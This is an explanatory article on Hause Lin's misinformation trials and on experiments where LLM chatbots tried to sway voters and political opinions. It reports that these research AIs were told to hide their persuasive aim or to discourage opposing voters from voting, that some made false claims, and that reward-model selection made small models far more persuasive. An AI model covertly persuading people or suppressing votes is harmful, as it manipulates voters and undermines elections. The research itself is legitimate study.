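# Hause Lin's experiments on political persuasion by conversational AI

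## Hause Lin's career and his research on misinformation

Hause Lin is a psychologist and computational neuroscientist who studies why people share false information online and how conversations with artificial intelligence change political opinions. In 2025 he led a study in *Nature* in which chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text, argued for candidates in real elections. The same year he co-wrote a ten-author study in *Science* on what makes LLMs persuasive. Lin came to both studies from research on misinformation, much of it with Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. That research also relied on randomly assigning people to groups and testing for small differences between them.

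Lin did his doctoral work in psychology at the University of Toronto. His profile on a forum for psychology software lists decision making, self-control and cognitive control (the ability to hold attention and behaviour to a goal) among his subjects. He trained in Michael Inzlicht's Work and Play Lab, and the Toronto Decision Neuroscience Laboratory also lists him as a former graduate student. His research on mental effort continued into 2024, when *Nature Human Behaviour* published "An experimental manipulation of the value of effort"; Neurotree's *Hause Lin* page lists Lin as first author and Inzlicht as last. By then he had moved to postdoctoral work with Rand at MIT and with Pennycook at Regina and Cornell. The Decision Neuroscience Laboratory now lists him as a research scientist at Washington University in St. Louis.

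Lin's role differed greatly between the two 2025 papers. He is first among eight authors on the *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, according to the list Alonso Arechar (2026) keeps for Rand's website. He is sixth on the *Science* study. In that study's preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) credit Lin with hosting models (running them so that participants could talk to them) and with reviewing and editing the text. They credit other people with the idea, the design, the model training and the data analysis.

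### Randomized experiments and two ways to state a change

A randomized experiment assigns people to groups by chance. One group gets the treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot or an advertisement, and the control group gets nothing or something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Asking only treated people the same question before and after would not be enough, because opinions change with the news and some people answer differently the second time. These changes happen in the control group too, so comparing the two groups separates them from the effect of the treatment.

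Hackenburg and colleagues measure persuasion by having participants rate a political statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between people whom an LLM tried to persuade and a control group that had no such conversation. If the control group averaged 50 and the treated group averaged 54, the effect would be 4 points.

Lin's misinformation trials mostly report relative changes, while the persuasion experiments mostly report percentage points, so their main results cannot be compared directly. If 10 in 100 people in a control group share a false story and 9 in 100 do in the treated group, sharing is one percentage point lower in absolute terms and 10% lower in relative terms. The relative figure usually sounds bigger, and it does not show the starting level. A 10% fall could also be a drop from 10 people in 10,000 to 9.

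### Rating the quality of news sources

To measure whether people are sharing less misinformation, researchers must first decide what counts as misinformation. Fact-checkers can judge only a small fraction of what people post, so many researchers score the website, or domain, that a link leads to and treat every link to it alike. Several organizations produce these scores using different criteria. To test whether the scores agree, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 domains in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*.

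| Rating set | Domains rated | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Nine weighted criteria of credibility and transparency |
| Jana Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy and transparency, coded from existing lists of problematic sites |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual reporting and bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Unreliable sites only, taken from Media Bias/Fact Check's low ratings |
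| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and bias, with analysts from left, right and centre |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | How far they trusted each site |

After putting every set on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers correlated them in pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the sets agree fairly well about which sites are better than others, but they don't agree on where "low quality" begins. NewsGuard's guideline sets the cutoff at 0.60, which would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated and only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated, partly because the two had picked very different sites to rate. The six sets are also not all independent, given where the Iffy index gets its list. Some pairs share few sites; for example, only 44 of the fact-checkers'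 60 have a NewsGuard rating.

To get one score per site, the team first used a program to predict each missing rating from the ratings the site did have, a step called imputation. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the ratings that captured as much of their variation as possible. The ratings filled 16 columns, because three of the six sources score more than one quality, and the combination captured 68% of the variation. The published version leaves out NewsGuard, whose terms forbid including it, but the results are very similar. On the final scale, Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0. The team chose, from several filled-in versions of the data, the one in which the sources agreed most, so the correlations between the original ratings are better evidence of agreement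 than the filled-in data.

A domain score does not show whether a particular article is true. Lin, Lasser and colleagues point out that the *New York Times* can run slanted pieces, and that poor sites often reprint sound reports from the Associated Press. Averaging the six sources would also not remove a bias they all shared. The scores are better suited to studying large numbers of links, where errors on single articles partly cancel out. Lin used them this way to analyse advertising experiments he and his colleagues had run on Twitter in 2021 and 2022.

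### Accuracy prompts as advertisements

People are fairly good at telling true headlines from false ones when asked to. Yet Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) found, as earlier studies had, that whether a COVID-19 headline was true made little difference to whether people said they would share it. Lin, interviewed for *In Conversation* while at MIT, attributed this to the advertising model. He said that websites earn money from attention, that surprising content holds attention, and that over the years people have lost the habit of thinking about accuracy. His remedy was an accuracy prompt, a message that takes two or three seconds and reminds people to consider whether content is true before they share it. The prompt doesn't need a fact-checker because it doesn't refer to any particular claim.

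In survey experiments, accuracy prompts typically cut people's stated intention to share false claims by 9% to 10%, but participants knew they were in a study and reported only what they would do. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested the prompts' effect on real behaviour in two trials that delivered them as ads. Lin shares first authorship with Haritz Garro of Meta. A team at Meta ran the Facebook trial, and an academic team ran the Twitter trial. The paper still seems to be a preprint. Northwestern University's listing dates it to 2024 and names no journal, and it is not among the 2025, 2026 or in-press papers that Alonso Arechar lists for Rand.

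The Facebook trial included 33,043,471 users in the United States in January and February 2023. Most came from a broad sample, to which Meta added roughly 350,000 users who had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. Over three weeks, treated users saw 3.2 accuracy prompts on average. The prompts were images with tips for critical thinking, a nine-second video, a poll, or a statement that most Americans value accurate news. Control users saw ordinary advertisements in the same slots. The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first ad. Fact-checkers, a panel of users and a Meta classifier identified the misinformation.

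In the week before the trial, 93.5% of the users had shared no misinformation. The ads had no detectable effect on this group, and they could not have reduced sharing by anyone who was not going to share misinformation anyway. Among users who had recently shared misinformation, the chance of sharing it in that hour fell by 2.6%.

In absolute terms, the fall was 5.7 people in 10,000, or 2.6% of the control group's rate. In the control group, 23,318 of 1,064,781 recent sharers shared misinformation in the hour (219 in 10,000), compared with 22,684 of 1,063,530 in the treated group (213 in 10,000). The ad therefore stopped about one in every 1,750 recent sharers who were shown it from sharing misinformation in the next hour. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.8 to 9.6 people in 10,000, so the effect is very likely real but its size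 is uncertain by a factor of about five.

The trial detected no lasting effect from the prompts. Over the full three weeks, about 73% of recent sharers shared some misinformation, whether or not they saw the prompts. One ad a week is little exposure, and Lin, Garro and colleagues concluded that a reminder probably does little after the browsing session ends.

The Twitter trial used a stronger dose. In three experiments between October 2021 and April 2022, the academic team showed users about three accuracy prompts a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 different videos so that people would not tune them out. The 75,763 users had all recently shared questionable material:

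- 32,888 had shared links to low-quality sites.
- 23,833, mostly in Canada, had used hashtags of the 2022 truckers' protest against vaccination rules.
- 19,042 had posted about the "deep state".

The outcome for the two American groups was the number of retweets linking to sites that scored 0.70 or lower on the combined scale from Lin's 2023 study. That cut-off is broad enough to include Fox News and MSNBC as well as Infowars, but the result was fairly stable at cut-offs from 0.40 to 0.80. For the Canadians, the team counted protest hashtags.

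Treated users shared 3.7% less of this material than the control group. That figure includes everyone the researchers assigned to the ads, though Twitter never showed one to about 40% of them. Dividing the effect in each experiment by the share of users who saw an ad gives an estimated 6.3% reduction among those users. The effect showed no sign of fading during the campaigns. The prompts did not detectably reduce the sharing of other posts in either trial, which matters to platforms that depend on user activity. The 2023 study *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* had found the same in a simulated setting, where prompts raised the quality of the news people shared without affecting their social posts and likes.

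The Twitter figure is uncertain. A fourth experiment, on 81,290 users who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently, found no effect, and pooling all four experiments left no detectable overall effect. The researchers had preregistered their analysis for the two smaller experiments behind the 3.7% figure, but not for the largest. The proportion of users' tweets that were low quality did not detectably change either. However, the Facebook trial found the same difference between recent and earlier sharers, which supports focusing on recent ones.

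Small effects can still be worthwhile, because when someone does not share a post, their followers do not see it from them and cannot pass it on. Measures aimed at specific posts appear to be much stronger once applied. In the Facebook data, resharing of a post almost stopped after fact-checkers flagged it, though some of that drop may only reflect the posts' age. But fact-checkers flag few posts and flag them late, so the case for prompts is that they can also apply to posts nobody has checked yet.

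### The dispute over who responds

In a 2022 letter, Steve Rathje and colleagues argued from a meta-analysis that accuracy prompts have little or no effect on American conservatives. If so, the prompts would miss many of the people that Lin's trials set out to reach. In the Twitter trial, the researchers inferred each user's party from the politicians and organizations they followed, and found no significant difference in the prompts' effect between Republicans and Democrats. But the average effect was −0.038 on the model's scale, and the interval for the gap between the parties ran from −0.072 to 0.031, which includes a gap as large as the effect itself. On Facebook, the researchers compared users by age, gender and education, but reported no comparison by party. Brian Guay, Adam Berinsky, Pennycook and Rand examine partisan differences in fake news sharing and in the response to accuracy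 prompts in a paper now in press at the *Journal of Politics*.

Clara Pretus and colleagues raised a related doubt in 2023. They argued that much misinformation touches "sacred values", the ones most central to a person's political identity, and that reminders about accuracy will not influence people on those values. Two of the three Twitter experiments recruited users like this, who posted about the deep state or in support of the truckers' protest, and the combined result still showed a fall in misinformation sharing. This is evidence against the view that prompts have no effect on such users, but it doesn't show whether they shared fewer of the posts they cared about most or fewer of those they passed on without much thought.

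Sincere belief is the harder problem. Lin, Garro and colleagues accept that a prompt reduces sharing only to the extent that people think the content is false. Someone who believes a false claim can consider its accuracy carefully and still share it. Among recent sharers in the broad Facebook sample, the proportion who shared misinformation in the hour after the ad was about 3.5% lower in the treated group. Among those whom Meta had added because of their record of repeated sharing, it was about 1.4% lower, which could be due to chance. The difference between these two reductions could also be due to chance, but it is consistent with the sceptics' expectation that prompts have a weaker effect on the people who share the most.

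Later field experiments have not settled the matter. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) found no effect in a trial on Twitter, by then renamed X. They blame the platform's imprecise matching of ads to users. Only about 7.5% of the people they targeted saw the intervention, so the trial provides little evidence about whether it works. They also found that the answer can change with the statistical method and the time window (one, six or twenty-four hours). This is a problem for everyone in the field, including Lin, and the main Facebook result relies on a one-hour window.

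Lin has since managed the ads for a campaign against ethnic hate speech and contributed to the data collection and analysis. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) showed 42-second videos of Nigerian celebrities to X users who had engaged with such speech. Among 73,136 users, hate posts fell by 2.5% across everyone assigned to the videos and by an estimated 5.5% among the 45.8% whom the ads reached, close to the Twitter figures for accuracy prompts. About three quarters of the fall persisted over the following four months. But total posting also fell, by 4.6%, so some of the drop in hate posts may be due to people using X less. The videos had no significant effect on the users whose earlier posts had been the most hateful.

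## How far conversations with AI moved voters, and what that means for elections

Lin's chatbot experiments measured which candidate people preferred before and after a short conversation with an AI that argued for one side, whereas his advertising trials measured what people shared online. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports the chatbot experiments, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran before three national elections and a state ballot measure.

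### How the experiments worked

The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, about two months before the presidential election, with 2,306 people from two online survey panels. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100, and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day.
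2. They picked the policy issue, or the personal quality in a candidate, that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. Chance decided whether a person got policies or qualities.
3. They exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that the researchers had assigned at random to argue for Harris or for Trump.
4. They answered the questions from the first step again.

The conversation took about eight minutes. The AI received the participant's earlier answers, could search the web, and had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based. One goal was to raise support for its candidate. The other was to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opposing voters less likely to.

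Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not which model. The researchers told them that it was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. In a debriefing, they disclosed that the AI had been instructed to persuade. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes participants as knowing the AI would try to persuade them, which does not fit the supplementary information. What participants knew matters for elections because people may resist an AI more if they think it is partisan.

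In the week before the same election, 501 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The team added Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) after a referee criticized the paper's focus on the United States. In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the team explains that both countries had major elections coming up and that some of its members knew them well (Lin and Pennycook for Canada, Gabriela Czarnek for Poland).

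For these later experiments, the researchers had everyone discuss a policy issue and no longer had the AI try to discourage opposing voters. Some participants talked to a restricted AI, such as one told to avoid facts, so the main estimates come from the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked to the standard version.

### Preferences, intended votes and turnout

In the three election experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to an AI arguing for one candidate with people who talked to an AI arguing for the rival, without a neutral control group. The persuasive effect is therefore the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions, and each AI accounts for only part of it.

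| Election | Gap in preference, 0 to 100 scale (95% interval) | Gap in intended vote, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Mark Carney 8.4, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 |

In Canada and Poland, each AI moved the average participant by about 5 points from where they started. The Polish figures for intended vote refer to the first round. When the researchers asked about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the gaps were larger, at 11.4 and 13.3 points respectively.

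Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved the most. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the policy-focused pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters reached 10 points, according to *Studies* (2025), an AFP report in The Star. Supporters had less room to move because many started at or near the end of the scale.

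These figures for opposing voters compare answers before and after the conversation, so they are weaker evidence than the gap between the two AIs. Someone who starts at 100 can only go down, so small random variation in people's answers will look like persuasion. Lin and colleagues make the same point about likelihood of voting in Poland, which fell slightly among people who started at 100%.

The Massachusetts experiment included a control conversation for people with strong views. Strong opponents of legalization ended up 14.8 points more favourable after talking to the AI that argued for it than after the control conversation, but this estimate is based on only 99 people and its interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points. Strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less favourable after talking to the AI that argued against legalization than after the control conversation. Among the 193 people with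 views in between, those who talked to the AI arguing for legalization ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the AI arguing against it, the largest gap in any of the experiments.

Participants' intended votes shifted along with their preferences. Rand told AFP that "roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched". The authors gave the referees a matching figure for people who had not initially supported the AI's candidate. Among all Canadians who talked to the standard AI, the share intending to vote for its candidate rose less, by 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

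In the United States, each AI also raised turnout intentions among its own candidate's supporters, by 2.4 points for Harris's and 2.6 for Trump's. The effect was much stronger among people who were not already certain to vote. The attempt to keep opposing voters at home, which 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* calls voter suppression, had no detectable effect. In Canada, neither AI detectably raised turnout intentions among its candidate's supporters as a whole. In Poland, only the pro-Trzaskowski AI did, by 4.4 points.

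Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University who was not part of the team, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the bot in the American experiment changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own. The main scale can't be used to test this, because it measures preference for one candidate over the other. However, the conversations had no detectable effect on Americans' feelings towards either party. Canadians did warm to the party whose leader the AI favoured, by 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives, relative to people who talked to the AI that favoured the other leader.

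### Why the American effect was smaller

The effects in Canada and Poland were about 3.5 times as large as the effect in the United States, according to figures in the supplementary information. The draft passages in the replies to referees describe this difference both as two to three times and as an order of magnitude, but "an order of magnitude" is wrong for these experiments.

Part of the difference between countries comes from what people talked about. Half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, and the AIs were less persuasive on those. The regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points after policy conversations and 1.9 after personality conversations. In policy conversations alone, the Canadian and Polish effects were about 2.6 times as large as the American one.

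The authors suggest three explanations for the rest. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so new arguments had less to add. The United States has a two-party contest, while Canada and Poland have several parties. And the AI in the American experiment may have sent mixed messages, because it had to win over opposing voters while discouraging them from voting.

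The Massachusetts result fits the first explanation best. Those participants were also Americans, and they moved a long way on a question they had probably heard far fewer arguments about. But the experiments can't separate the explanations, because the country, the candidates and the AI's instructions all changed together.

### Statistical doubts

One anonymous referee objected that the paper tested dozens of outcomes and subgroups. With a conventional threshold, about one in 20 tests will look significant by chance when there is no real effect, so a paper with enough tests will contain some false findings. The authors at first resisted correcting for the number of tests. They replied that they had registered one or two main outcomes for each experiment in advance, and that a correction would change the significance of a result but not its size.

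When the referee repeated the objection, the authors added q-values, which estimate what share of the results at least as strong as a given one are false positives. The q-value for the main effect is below 0.001 in all three elections. One comparison, between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics, was no longer statistically significant, and the authors removed their discussion of it. The referee had no further concerns.

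The correction for multiple comparisons does little to test the weaker findings. The difference between policy and personality has a p-value of 0.035 and a q-value of 0.022, so it looks stronger after correction than before. This can happen when many of the tests are highly significant, and the authors included robustness checks that estimate the same strong effects again. The main effect also appeared in two more countries, and was larger there, which is a better answer to the worry about false positives.

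In their signed referee report, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai asked whether a scale that forces a choice between two candidates exaggerates persuasion. Lin and his co-authors replied that answers to the question about intended vote, which also offered other candidates and abstention, shifted by a similar amount.

### What remained after a month

Between 4 October and 2 November 2024, the researchers recontacted the American participants, on average 41 days after the conversation, and 84% responded. They estimated that 34% of the change measured immediately after the conversation remained, with an interval from 23% to 44%. The estimate falls to 25% under the pessimistic assumption that everyone who didn't respond had returned to their starting point.

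This estimate lacks the main advantage of a randomized experiment because it counts everyone whose rating changed, whatever the cause. Some people may have shifted simply because they spent eight minutes thinking about taxes or abortion, and if that shift lasted, it would count as persistence. Lin and colleagues accept that the analysis is correlational but think such outside causes are unlikely over so short a time.

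The direct test compares the two AI groups at the follow-up. By then the gap between them was 26% of its original size, or about three quarters of a point, and could be due to chance. The researchers had expected this test to be weak, because in their simulations it detected a lasting effect in only 41% of cases, compared with 85% for their preferred method. Most likely, some of the effect survived, but the direct comparison can't rule out that none did. The results for voting intentions were also mixed, with a gap of 3.0 points remaining in intended votes for Harris but none in intended votes for Trump.

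### From a survey to an election

No one knows whether the conversations changed any votes. The researchers debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it, so the experiments measure only what people said they would do.

AIhub and 404 Media both describe the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters as about four times the effect of traditional video advertisements. That compares the AI's effect on a particularly responsive group with the typical effect of advertisements. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. In the American experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after the pro-Harris conversations, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after the pro-Trump ones. These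 effects are larger than advertising's, but not by much in absolute terms, as Lin and his co-authors conceded in a draft of their discussion. The Canadian shifts of 5.0 and 7.2 points are well above the advertising estimate.

An advertisement also reaches people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot reaches only people willing to talk to it. If one voter in 100 talked to a pro-Harris chatbot and the whole 2.1-point rise lasted until election day, Harris's share of the national vote would go up by about 0.02 points. Such a chatbot would have to reach a large part of the electorate to matter outside a very close race, and the rival campaign could run one too.

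In their draft discussion, Lin and his colleagues call getting voters to engage "a major challenge", particularly the opposing voters who responded most. They also acknowledge that people who join survey panels and agree to talk to an AI may be easier to persuade than those who would decline. Their exploratory analyses are consistent with this, showing larger effects among people who trust AI and smaller ones among the politically involved. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

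Persuasive AI might still reach voters who don't seek out a campaign's chatbot. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher at Northwestern University, told Science News that someone could ask an assistant about dinner and hear that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. But a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than three rounds of argument about the issue a person cares about most, and Lin's experiments do not show what effect it would have.

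### Warnings of political bias

Participants had heard that the AI was neutral, so the effect might shrink if voters doubted its neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026). Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried to change that belief over three rounds.

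Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models can be biased, but not in which direction. Two more groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. To strengthen the warning, the researchers also showed one of these two groups a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those given the strongest one. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more. The warning weakened persuasion among both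 Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them.

Most of the effect therefore remained after a warning that explicitly challenged the AI's neutrality. The result may not apply directly to elections, because ChatGPT was defending the consensus of economists, not a candidate, and the participants were again taking a survey. A chatbot that openly belonged to a campaign would also be more plainly partisan than ChatGPT with a warning, so its persuasive effect might fall by more than 28%.

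### How the authors and referees judged the risk

In the AFP report, Rand says the effects are enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. But in their replies to referees, Lin and his co-authors argue only that such models could meaningfully influence election results "if deployed at large scale", and their draft discussion says that the models' effectiveness in a real campaign remains to be seen. Their argument about elections depends mostly on the condition about scale, which the experiments did not test.

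The second referee questioned whether the findings were alarming. The referee wrote that the AI had been polite and fairly accurate, and that a reader might find the results "mildly reassuring" compared with cable news, social media and the theories of friends and relatives. The referee added that chatbots could make it easier for inattentive citizens to get accurate information. At the time, the paper covered only the United States, where the effect on candidate preference was smallest. The argument also depends on how accurate the AIs were, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. The authors nevertheless softened their language. They changed the end of the abstract from the threat from AI to its "important role" in future elections, and in the discussion they changed "dire consequences" for democracy to "profound" ones.

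## Model size, training and personalization as sources of persuasiveness

The election experiments measured how much AI can sway voters, but they did little to separate the features that make an AI persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues studied those features in the *Science* study, for which Lin hosted models. They varied the model's size, its post-training and the information it had about the person it was talking to. Post-training shapes how a model behaves in conversation, after a first stage in which the model learns from large amounts of text.

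### Three experiments in the United Kingdom

The study consists of three experiments that ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They involved 42,357 UK adults, and the study's total of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every experiment they joined. Participants went through much the same steps as Lin's voters, but rated a political position instead of two candidates. The researchers used a politically balanced set of 707 positions, including that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

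Each participant talked to one of 19 LLMs, which had instructions to argue for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Conversations could last two to ten turns. Participants earned their fee after two, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

Most people in the control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as dogs or office work. Each persuasive effect is therefore the influence of a single AI, not the gap between two rival ones, so a 10-point effect in this study is about twice what each AI achieved in Canada or Poland.

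Hackenburg and colleagues first tested whether conversation adds anything to a written argument. Participants who only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points further. For OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The paper reports these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

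A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This is better evidence of persistence than the 34% from Lin's American follow-up, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups at both times. But the advantage of conversation over reading a written message had almost disappeared, as the conversation's effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0.

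### Model scale

Model scale here means the computation used in the first stage of training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that differ in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. They gave the open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that these models differed only in scale and the first stage of training. The other models came with their developers' post-training. The table shows a selection of the models, and the figures for OpenAI's and xAI's models are outside estimates.

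| Model | Training computation (10²¹ operations) | Post-training by | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | Researchers | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | Researchers | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | Researchers | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1,296 | Alibaba | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | Researchers | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | about 38,100 | OpenAI | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | about 38,100 | OpenAI | 11.8 |
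| GPT-4.5 | about 210,000 | OpenAI | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 464,000 | xAI | 9.1 |

Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.59-point larger persuasive effect (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models with identical post-training, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The relationship is logarithmic, so twice the gain requires a hundred times the computation.

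Among the seven models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimate is only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The interval includes zero, but also an effect as large as the one in the open models. Companies train their models in different ways and do not disclose how. If the company with the largest model uses post-training that makes it less persuasive, the effects of size and post-training offset each other, and comparing the finished products can't separate them.

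Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o avoids this problem, because they are probably the same size and any difference between them should come from later training. The unmodified March 2025 version was 3.15 points more persuasive than the unmodified August 2024 one. The fitted line predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in computation, so OpenAI's changes had about the same effect. The difference between the versions is 3.50 points if the comparison includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion method to both.

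### Training a model to persuade

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive, so in their second experiment Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of post-training explicitly aimed at persuasion.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples so that it learns to imitate them. The researchers predicted each participant's final rating in the first experiment from their initial rating, the issue and their personal characteristics. They selected the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the models on about 9,000 of these. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason for the small gain is that a conversation can succeed because the participant was in a receptive mood, in which case the text contains little worth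 imitating.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies, to select the AI's replies without training the AI itself. To build it, the researchers cut off 56,283 earlier conversations at different points and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the experiment, the AI wrote 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

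The reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the open models (interval 1.89 to 2.75). It added only 0.63 points to that of commercial models, on average across two experiments, even though the later experiment used 20 candidate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The largest gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, weak model with a lot of room to improve. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. This 51% increase appears to be the source of the paper's headline figure, that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The same method raised the effect of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B by 28%, and the average gain for commercial models was about 6%.

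Hackenburg and colleagues infer from the small model's result that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards of commercial models. But their system also relied on GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, to score every reply. Anyone copying the method without a commercial model would need an open substitute for GPT-4o and tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. The researchers didn't test how well such a substitute would work.

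### Personalization

A common fear about persuasive AI is that it will tailor its arguments to each person's weak points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- **Instructions:** the AI received the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained models on successful conversations, about half of which included personal information.
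- **Reward model:** the model that chose between replies also knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics and trust in AI, and how much the issue mattered to them.

Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points without it, and no single estimate exceeded one point. The effect is very likely real, but it is about a quarter of the gain from a tenfold increase in computation. Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments, so Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as evidence that people differ little in which arguments they respond to.

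Another possible explanation is that an AI without personal information can still read what the participant writes and respond to it. The experiments measured the value of giving the AI information in advance, beyond what it could pick up during the conversation. They don't show how persuasive an AI would be if it ignored the participant's replies.

In Lin's Polish election experiment, an AI instructed not to personalize its arguments was not significantly less persuasive than the standard version. This fits the British result, but the Polish estimates are so uncertain that the comparison could easily have missed a half-point loss in persuasiveness.

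In the American experiment, by contrast, conversations with more personalized replies tended to be more persuasive, according to a referee's summary in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The referee objected that this was only a correlation. People who say more about themselves give the AI more to respond to, and they may also be more open to changing their minds. The British experiments are better evidence because they avoid this problem by assigning people to a personalized AI at random.

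Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, instructions, post-training and personalization. They used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations with the most persuasive set-ups. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points.

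### Whether post-training matters more than scale

The paper concludes that the persuasive power of "current and near-future AI" will probably come more from post-training and instructions than from scale or personalization. The preprint introduced this conclusion with the words "Contrary to popular concerns", which the accepted version omits.

Scale made the biggest difference in the study. Among models with identical post-training, the persuasive effect rose from 1.2 points for the smallest to 8.7 for the largest, and no kind of post-training added nearly as much. But the largest model took about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, and companies that already train the biggest models would find it very hard to repeat an increase of that size.

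For commercial models, the evidence on scale depends on guesses about their size. One table in the paper estimates GPT-4o at 38,100, while another gives about 153,000 in the same units. On the fitted line, a fourfold error changes the predicted persuasive effect by about one point. The estimate for GPT-4.5 relies on comments from industry insiders. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o doesn't depend on their exact size, but it assumes that OpenAI changed only the post-training.

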